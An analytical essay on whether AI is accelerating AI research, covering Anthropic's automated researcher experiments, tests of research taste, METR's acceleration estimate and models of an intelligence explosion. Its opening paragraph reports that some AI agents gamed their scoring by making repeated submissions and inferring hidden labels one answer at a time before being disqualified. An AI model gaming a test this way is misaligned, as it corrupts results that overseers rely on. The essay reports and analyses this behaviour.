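The agents could also submit as many solutions as they liked and see the score each time. With enough attempts, some methods will score well by luck, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made their test data part of the search. Some agents worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had foreseen none of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

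The methods' results on problems the agents had not worked on are therefore more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in a mathematics task and 47% in a coding task, about double the human result for coding. The next best recovered 75% in mathematics but reduced performance in coding, because it relied on the strong model's unaided guesses, which were much worse for code. So the agents had found at least one method that worked beyond the data they had tuned it on.

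When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a full-size model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment, well below the best. They tried no other method at this scale, and they suspect they used this one badly, because they asked Sonnet 4 to choose between two answers without reasoning first. The failure is weak evidence that the agents' ideas can't work at scale, but Anthropic has not shown that any of them does.

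### Whether many ideas can replace good ones

Favaro and Clark say that people's only meaningful contribution to this experiment was setting the direction. The researchers gave each agent a short, vague starting point, such as looking inside the strong model or reweighting the data, and the agents recovered 97% of the gap. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, as Salvaggio would have predicted, and recovered a little under 70%.

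Claude was not good at supplying those words itself. During development, the team had it write a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to pursue. The pool leaned heavily towards a few approaches, especially having a model learn from its own predictions, and many ideas that sounded principled did not work. More rounds of generating and debating ideas helped somewhat. The person's contribution may still be fairly easy to automate, because a program could hand out starting points from a list of known approaches. Choosing an approach that isn't on any list would be harder to automate.

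Wen and colleagues ask whether research needs taste or only variety. An elegant idea may do worse than a plain one, and if experiments are cheap, agents can try everything and keep what works. Suppose a gifted researcher's ideas succeed one time in 10 and Claude's one time in 100. Claude would need about 90 more attempts for each success. An attempt in this experiment cost about $40, so the extra attempts would cost about $3,600. If each attempt required a $1 million training run, the extra attempts would cost about $90 million.

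Trying ideas on small models first keeps costs down only if success on a small model predicts success on a large one, which is why the result with Sonnet 4 matters so much for the argument. If small-model experiments are a poor guide, somebody still has to judge which of a hundred promising ideas to test on a large model.

The agents may also help ease the shortage of examples from which models could learn such judgement. Researchers normally publish only what worked, while automated agents also record every failed attempt. Wen and colleagues expect these records to be useful for training later agents. A model trained on records of thousands of failed research projects, with the reasons they failed, would have something like the experience through which people acquire taste. That experience would still come mostly from small experiments with quick results.

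### Choosing the next step

Favaro and Clark's most direct evidence on judgement comes from real research sessions at Anthropic from January to March 2026, in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher pursued a direction that led away from the solution. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

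Because of how Anthropic chose these moments, we can't conclude that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. Suppose two equally good researchers, Ana and Ben, each make a poor choice a third of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Ben will have chosen well in two thirds of the cases where Ana chose badly, so he will look far better if they are compared only on those cases. Comparing them only on the cases where Ana chose well would have the opposite effect, since Ben could never look better and would often look worse.

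Anthropic also ran the comparison on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models did better only about 20% of the time. How Claude would do across all decisions depends on how often researchers choose badly. If they did so one time in ten, and Mythos Preview did better in 64% of those cases and 20% of the others, it would make the better suggestion 24% of the time. For it to do better half the time, researchers would have to choose badly in more than two thirds of their decisions. This calculation is rough, since many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and the 20% figure is for the models in general rather than Mythos Preview specifically.

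A model whose suggestions are usually worse than the researcher's own plan could still be useful, because the researcher can ignore them and may recognise a better idea. When people were about to waste time, Mythos Preview suggested something better in nearly two-thirds of cases. But it could not have identified those cases, and in the others its advice would mostly have been worse.

Using Claude as the judge could bias the results, because it might prefer another Claude's suggestions for resembling what it would have written. Anthropic used the 127 strong moments to check for this. The result is reassuring, since a judge that always favoured Claude would have favoured it there too.

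They do not protect against hindsight. The judge had the outcome of the researcher's step, but nobody had carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge had to estimate its result. If the judge simply marked down steps that had turned out badly and marked up those that had turned out well, the models would win often where the researcher had gone wrong and rarely where the researcher had chosen well, which is the pattern Anthropic found. To rule this out, Anthropic could carry out both steps in a sample of cases and compare the results.

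Hindsight can't easily explain why newer models did better, because all of them were tested on the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% amounts to about 17 more wins out of 129. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is roughly 1 to 25 percentage points, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Claude probably got better at proposing next steps over those five months, unless it mainly got better at writing suggestions that appeal to another Claude.

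### Telling good questions from bad ones

Choosing the next step is a small decision within a project that somebody else chose. Other tests come closer to measuring a senior researcher's judgement, and the models' results on them are much less impressive than their results on optimising code.

Before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, an outside partner gave an early version of it a machine learning problem whose solution depended on five unpublished insights. The model rediscovered four, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find, test and implement those four. The testers saw the model form hypotheses and reason well about a complex problem. But it was poor at judging the quality of its own ideas, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. These weaknesses and a tight time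 limit kept it from finding the fifth insight.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can recognise a good research proposal. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. From the scores that researchers felt strongly about, the team built 92 pairs in which one proposal was better than the other. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than guessing. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

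A political science study separates choosing a question from answering it more cleanly. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. This fits with TasteVal, where models also outperformed human experts at designing and interpreting experiments but did not have to choose the problem.

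*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November tests of public models, which included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. Doing this well requires deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how a test might mislead. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

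Models also do worse on the research companies need done than their benchmark scores suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons inferred from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the way Naam converts benchmark scores into hours. But Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models weaker on tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. One possible reason is poor judgement. Another is that real work depends on facts about a company's systems and plans that a model may not have.

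### What a proof shows about taste

The best evidence that AI can do original research comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. VP ≠ VNP had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson describes these proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The quantum computing conjecture that Clark cites was resolved in the same month.

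These proofs show that models can do more than rearrange what people have already worked out, and that they have some of the abilities that make up research taste. To find a long proof, a system has to guess which intermediate results would help, notice when an approach is hopeless and return to an earlier idea. Each intermediate result is a small problem that the system chose for itself.

But it chose them to reach a goal that people had set. An AI system working on a conjecture can judge every intermediate result by whether it brings the proof closer. A researcher has no such target when deciding whether an AI company should next improve its training data, change the design of its networks or look for a fault in its tests.

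The published proofs are also successes picked from an unknown number of attempts. When a Google system tried about 700 of Erdős's problems earlier in the year, it found apparently new solutions to only five and already published solutions to eight more. A company that can afford to run its agents on hundreds of conjectures doesn't need to know in advance which ones they can settle, as it would if it could afford only three attempts.

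A better test of taste in mathematics would have AI systems propose new conjectures. Mathematicians could rate the conjectures without knowing their source, then check after a few years which ones had led to further work. An AI company could run a similar test on its own research much sooner, because it already has records of its past projects, including unpublished failures that models could not have read about in their training data. It could show Claude the original proposals, without the results, and ask it which ones to fund. Senior researchers who had not worked on the projects would choose from the same proposals, and the company would count how many good projects Claude and the researchers had each picked.

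## Whether Anthropic's models are improving faster because of AI

Claude could speed up Anthropic's engineers without making the next Claude arrive sooner, if the extra work went into products or had to wait for chips. A more direct test of the essay's argument is whether Anthropic's models have begun to improve faster, and whether AI is the reason. Favaro and Clark offer public test results on the first question. METR investigated both questions inside the company between August and October 2026.

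### Time horizons and saturated benchmarks

In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark write that the length of the tasks models can complete now doubles about every four months, after years of doubling every seven months. The seven-month figure comes from METR (2026), which found a doubling time of 196 days for the best models from 2019 to 2025.

The essay's three example Claude models all beat the old trend, but they don't show growth getting steadily faster. The horizon rose from four minutes with Opus 3 to 90 minutes with Sonnet 3.7, doubling every 2.7 months. It then rose to 12 hours with Opus 4.6, doubling every four months.

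Three models are too few to establish a slowdown either, and the last estimate is very imprecise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization estimates a model's horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of a task. The curve is hard to fit if the model rarely fails, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of METR's hardest tasks. Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

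The essay's other public evidence is that models have saturated SWE-bench and CORE-Bench, meaning they score about as high as the tests allow. The limit is often below 100% because benchmarks contain faulty questions. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, have errors, and Lee notes that scores stopped rising at around 93%.

Saturation shows that models became much better at these tasks, but it is poor evidence that progress sped up. Benchmark scores tend to rise slowly while nearly all the tasks are too hard, quickly once models can manage the typical task, and slowly again near the top, even if the models' underlying ability grows at a constant rate. A saturated benchmark also can't measure further progress.

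### Checking the forecast

If the horizon was 12 hours in March 2026 and doubled every four months, it should have reached 48 hours in November. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours. In the same update, they estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, faster than the essay's figure, although growth from 12 hours to 27 in eight months would suggest doubling only about every seven months, as in the old trend.

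The two horizons come from different tasks. METR measured the 27 hours on a new, harder set, and a model's horizon depends on which tasks it attempts. Two tasks may each take a person ten hours, but one may be much harder for a model, for instance because its training included less similar work. A harder set therefore lowers every model's horizon. The doubling time measured on the new set can still be accurate, because it compares models on the same tasks.

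The two figures in the November update imply that the best public model in March would have had a horizon of about six hours on the new tasks. That is half the figure in the essay, although it is within the wide interval for Opus 4.6. To compare the trends properly, METR would have to run the same models on both sets of tasks and measure how much each model's horizon changes.

The essay's verbal forecast was more accurate than this extrapolation in hours. Favaro and Clark wrote that in 2026 AI could become able to do tasks that take a skilled person days, and 27 hours is more than three working days. Early in the year, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubted that her colleagues would still be able to measure such models by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that it no longer seemed plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by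 then. METR did build harder tasks, and its result is just above 24 hours.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Time horizons describe the whole industry and can't explain what caused a change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, tried to identify causes at one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

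METR relied on Anthropic's scores for the company's unreleased models instead of testing them itself. It also learned when each model had become available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can help with research for months before its public release, and some models are never released.

The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the index to keep tracking progress after models outgrow individual benchmarks. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores, so harder benchmarks can be added on the same scale. The size of a point is arbitrary, so the useful comparison is how fast scores rise in different periods.

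| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team, including redacted evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

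By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. The team's overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. The team compared the current rate with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. This makes them less likely to have read one into ambiguous data, but not all of them agreed with the result.

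### How to estimate a change of slope

AECI scores rose roughly in a straight line before October 2025. The simplest way to describe a later change of pace is to let the line bend on a chosen date:

Score = a + b × t + c × (time since the bend)

Here t is the date, a is the starting level, b is the old yearly gain, and c is the extra yearly gain after the bend. The last term is zero before the bend. The acceleration is (b + c) / b. If models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 28.5, c is 13.5 and the acceleration is 1.9.

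A line that is allowed to bend will always fit the data at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the trend changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* addresses this by comparing several shapes, including a straight line, a line with one bend and curves that steepen continuously. It chooses between the straight and bent lines using a standard criterion that penalises the bent line for its extra parameters, so it selects the bent line only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty.

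The acceleration is the new rate of improvement divided by the old one, so an error in the old rate matters as much as an error in the new one. Anthropic's models improved relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025, which may have made the estimate of the old rate too low. If their normal gain was 18 points a year instead of 15, the same 28.5 points would be an acceleration of about 1.6 times instead of 1.9.

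The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't allow for this. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models belong in the calculation. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes mostly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. So the benchmark scores alone do not rule out a very small acceleration, and METR's greater confidence depends partly on evidence that it could not publish.

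The figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case including their models distorts the comparison.

### A single jump at Mythos

Anthropic may have made one unusually good model rather than begun improving its models faster. Before Mythos Preview, its best models gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only one point above the trend, which is within the margin of error.

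*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests model size as one reason for the faster progress. Leaked information described Mythos Preview as the first of a new class of models, larger than the Opus models. Training a much bigger model than usual gives a one-time gain, after which progress may return to a slower pace.

A jump and a steeper slope look alike at first, but become easier to tell apart as new models arrive. A single gain of 5.8 points on top of the usual 13.6 would make one year's progress about 1.4 times normal, and the next year's would be normal again. A steeper slope would produce the larger gain every year. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are compatible with only a jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models METR included are not, because they continue above the old line. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7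 to 1.9.

The best description may combine a jump with a change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways. A line with a jump at Mythos and a different slope afterwards fit the data well, and the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. The figure was 1.69 if the slope changed ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which allows time for its help to affect later models. These fits rest on a handful of models with large error bars. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's models improved about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

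### Tuning to benchmarks

A company can raise its models' scores without making them much more useful, by training them on tasks that resemble the tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would make its own index higher than Epoch AI's independent one. But if Anthropic had always tuned its models to the same degree, every score would be too high and the slope would stay the same. For tuning to explain the faster rise since October 2025, Anthropic would have to have tuned its models more and more over that period.

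The ordinary Epoch index is a partial check, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the index also shows Anthropic's change of pace in late 2025. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic's private tests created the acceleration, but Anthropic may still have tuned its newer models more to public benchmarks. Ruling that out would require testing old and new Claude models on tasks written after all of them had finished training.

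Even a genuine improvement on benchmarks may not carry over to messier work. Naam reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could complete inside the company with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. These figures come from another company, but they cover the kind of work that METR's estimate for Anthropic leaves out.

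### How METR attributed the change to AI

Models generally get better when companies use more training compute, so compute is the obvious alternative to AI as an explanation for the faster improvement. Anthropic was already increasing its compute quickly before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the earlier rate of improvement, so compute could explain the faster rate only if its growth had also sped up. METR had internal records of compute for the different kinds of training, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR "confidently" ruled this explanation out.

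That left other causes, such as hiring, better training methods and AI itself. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR based this subjective estimate on interviews and internal data.

If Anthropic's models are now improving at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, they would improve at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. But METR would not be surprised by a total anywhere from 1.3 to three times the old rate. If AI's share of the increase is still 80%, it would be adding about a quarter of the old rate at the low end of that range and more than one and a half times the old rate at the high end.

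In METR's interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. That could speed up the models' improvement if, as the essay says, progress in AI research depends mostly on the number and speed of experiments. But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and one quoted by dprkay favoured an explanation that appears in METR's report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

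nostalgebraist proposes a specific alternative. In 2024 OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained on a large scale to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but they showed a similar one in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Perhaps Anthropic was just late to benefit from the same training method. METR's finding about compute does not necessarily refute this, because a better use of compute can speed up progress even if the total grows no faster than before.

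This fits METR's own view that AI was not the main cause at the start. The disagreement is about what has kept the faster pace going. Cotra (2026) suggests in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that part of the answer may be that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A new training method would then give a large gain that fades, and growing help from AI could have made up for the loss. But for AI's share to rise from a minority to 80% while scores kept climbing at a steady rate, the other factors would have had to fade about as fast as AI's help grew, which is possible but would be something of a coincidence. If dprkay is right that the pace picked up again during 2026, no such coincidence is needed.

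The two explanations also predict different things. If reasoning training is the cause, Anthropic's line should stay straight or flatten, and OpenAI, which has already had its speed-up, should not get a second. If AI is the cause, OpenAI's models should also be improving faster than they did in 2025, since its researchers have capable agents too.

### Whether staff are sped up enough

Cotra, who did not work on METR's study, estimates that AI must speed up researchers about 10 times to double the pace at which models improve, though she is very uncertain about the figure. A model's abilities depend on training compute and on how efficiently the company uses it. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If chips and labour matter equally, the gain in labour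 has to be the square of the gain in efficiency, so between four and nine times. The figure rises further as the easy improvements run out.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her estimate. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence.

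The match also depends on how much faster staff must work to speed up progress by a given amount. Anthropic had previously estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a staff speedup of about 40 times. By that estimate, even a true 12-fold speedup would be far too small, and something besides AI must explain much of the acceleration. Redwood Research put the required speedup at about five times, which would make 12 more than enough. The polls therefore support METR's attribution only if Anthropic's estimate is much too high.

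### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company did not want confidential details to help its competitors speed up. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say which of them depended on redacted material. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

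Outsiders can debate the 1.9 figure in some detail, because anyone can calculate a trend from the public models and METR's graph shows how the unreleased ones compare. The 80% figure is much harder to assess because, as Cotra notes, the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are redacted.

The redacted evidence doesn't necessarily all favour the alarming conclusion. Anthropic also removed the name of the non-AI factor that one of its researchers preferred as an explanation, so readers can't judge that alternative either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Informed people might therefore still disagree even if Anthropic published everything.

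Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up of its research, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version, Brinsa reports, the company put its central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found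 it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic could let a second team examine the same evidence without publishing it. The team would estimate AI's share of the acceleration before learning METR's reasons for its 80%. A similar answer would suggest that the evidence supports METR's figure, and a very different one would suggest that the figure depends heavily on who is judging. Outsiders may also be able to get the evidence without Anthropic's agreement. The writer Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report that way.

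## Whether the speed-up would feed on itself or meet limits

If AI is the main reason Anthropic's models now improve about 1.9 times as fast as before, better models should keep raising the pace. But any part of AI development that AI can't speed up will hold the pace back, as will a shortage of chips or easy improvements.

### Amdahl's law

In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark point to one such limit themselves. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

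Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and AI now does 80 hours' worth of it ten times faster. That part takes eight hours and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 hours and goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the project could go at most five times as fast.

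Suppose those 20 hours are the time people spend reviewing code, which Favaro and Clark call a new bottleneck at Anthropic. Review's share of the project has risen from 20% to 71%. Doubling Claude's coding speed again would cut the project to 24 hours, while halving the time people spend on review would cut it to 18. If people trusted Anthropic's automated reviewer enough to read less code themselves, it could therefore speed up the company's work more than a faster coding agent would.

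Favaro and Clark don't say what keeps Anthropic from pursuing all the ideas its staff now have. More independent agents would help if Anthropic lacks people to supervise the projects, but if it lacks chips to run the experiments, the agents would only add to the experiments waiting to run.

The share of the work that AI can do is also rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is a September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Clark, Geoffrey Hinton and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. It cites an Anthropic figure for the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, research and development would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% the speed-up would be tenfold, and at 99% it would be a hundredfold. Most of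 the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so a modest speed-up today is poor evidence that the eventual one will be modest.

### When automated research speeds itself up

Once AI does all the work, people no longer slow it down, but improvements may still get harder to find. Ord describes how economists model this, starting from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

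A is the level of technology, here the amount of AI work a company gets out of each chip. Ȧ is the rate at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers can duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number usually less than doubles what they achieve. The exponent β is above zero because later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones.

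Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as A rises. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

When AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the number of chips, C, multiplied by the work each chip does, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

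Ȧ / A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If the company gets no more chips, C is constant, and only the last term changes. Each improvement adds to the AI workforce but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Growth speeds up if the first effect is larger (λ > β), stays the same if the two are equal, and slows down if the second is larger (λ < β).

For example, suppose a company's AI becomes twice as efficient in the first year after full automation. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the sixth doubling takes six months and the eleventh takes three months. If the values are swapped, the sixth doubling takes two years and the eleventh takes four years. Progress continues in both cases, but only the first could lead to an intelligence explosion.

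In the first case, the equation taken literally has efficiency reaching infinity in less than eight years. Ord doesn't expect this, partly because each trip around the loop takes time. A company has to build and train a new system before that system can help with the next one. If this always takes some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

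Ord also points out that the equation accounts for a growing supply of AI labour but not for smarter AI. A company could put some of its effort into making its AI researchers more intelligent, so actual growth could be faster than the equation implies.

### Estimates of the condition

Researchers usually state the condition for accelerating growth as r > 1, where r is λ divided by β. The best-known recent estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. Their central estimates, as Chan and colleagues report them, are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

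Chan and colleagues caution that the data are limited and the model is simple. The result also depends heavily on how fast progress is at the start. In the example above, r is 1.5, near the middle of the estimates, but the pace would take about seven years to increase tenfold because the first doubling takes a year. For a tenfold increase in a year and a half, the first doubling would have to take about two and a half months. A fast start is possible, because automation could make the research workforce much larger. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level and cost no more to run than today's systems, one frontier developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers.

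The historical estimates may also overstate how much labour contributed. AI researchers had more and more chips for their experiments, and if the supply of chips grew in step with the number of researchers, some of the progress that the estimates attribute to labour was due to the chips. Redwood Research's formula raises labour to the power of 0.55 and experimental compute to the power of 0.45. Multiplying the estimates of r by 0.55 gives a range of 0.66 to 1.05, almost entirely below the threshold. On these assumptions, fully automated research would probably slow down unless the company kept adding chips.

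### Whether experiments need more chips

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that AI can write scripts and find bugs in hours instead of days, but testing the resulting ideas still requires cluster time, electricity and clean data. Faster labour then increases demand on the hardware.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips, the same measure Thomas Kwa used for code and other work. The table shows how much faster research would go if AI multiplied labour while the number of chips stayed the same. It uses Redwood Research's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for chips.

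| Increase in labour | Elasticity 0.5 (each needs the other) | Elasticity 1 (Redwood's formula) | Elasticity 2 (each can replace the other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.0 times | 3.5 times | 4.8 times |
| 100 times | 2.2 times | 12.6 times | 35 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 times | 45 times | 318 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the calculation is the same as Amdahl's law with p at 0.55, and research can never go more than 2.2 times as fast. The speed-ups predicted under the different assumptions differ by a factor of about two for a tenfold increase in labour, and by a factor of more than 100 for a thousandfold increase. Redwood Research trusts its formula only for increases of less than about 30 times, so evidence from today's companies is of little use for predicting what millions of AI researchers could do.

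Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for frontier AI companies. In their main model, labour and chips replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion. But they reach the opposite conclusion if progress depends on experiments at the scale of the largest AI systems, because each useful experiment needs more chips as those systems grow, and extra labour can't make up for them. They had little data on research compute or wages, and they could not determine from it which model is right.

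The dispute is therefore largely about how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to large ones, and AI may find better ways to do this. But researchers tried only one method from Anthropic's agents on a full-size model, and it brought no clear gain. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

### Where the chips would come from

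More compute for experiments may also explain part of Anthropic's recent acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so a company has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably did this. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that doesn't rule out growth in compute for experiments. If compute for experiments grew as fast as AI multiplied labour, Redwood's formula attributes only 55% of their joint effect to labour. AI's share of the acceleration would then fall from METR's 80% to 44%.

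Tadepalli does not have Anthropic's records and infers this from what a sensible company would do. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by a Claude model, notes that Tadepalli also assumes extra chips cost no more than the first ones. If extra chips cost much more, Anthropic would have added fewer, and AI would deserve more of the credit. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who, in an interview with METR, described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code.

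If Tadepalli is right, the speed-up will be harder to repeat. A company can move chips to research from training or from serving customers, but if it already uses a quarter of its chips for research, it can at most quadruple that amount, and only by giving up everything else. After that, it needs new chips. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use better software almost immediately. Favaro and Clark allow for the same limit in their scenario of a stall.

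A recent rise in the price of renting chips may be an early sign of scarcity. The price had been falling by about 30% a year, but Todd reported in spring 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that it had risen by 30% in four months. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. Todd reasons that if AI could do office work worth $50 an hour, the price of chips could rise a long way. A developer would then give up more income for each chip it used in experiments. It would also earn more from the chips it rented out or used for customers, and could order more, but factories and power stations would still take years to build.

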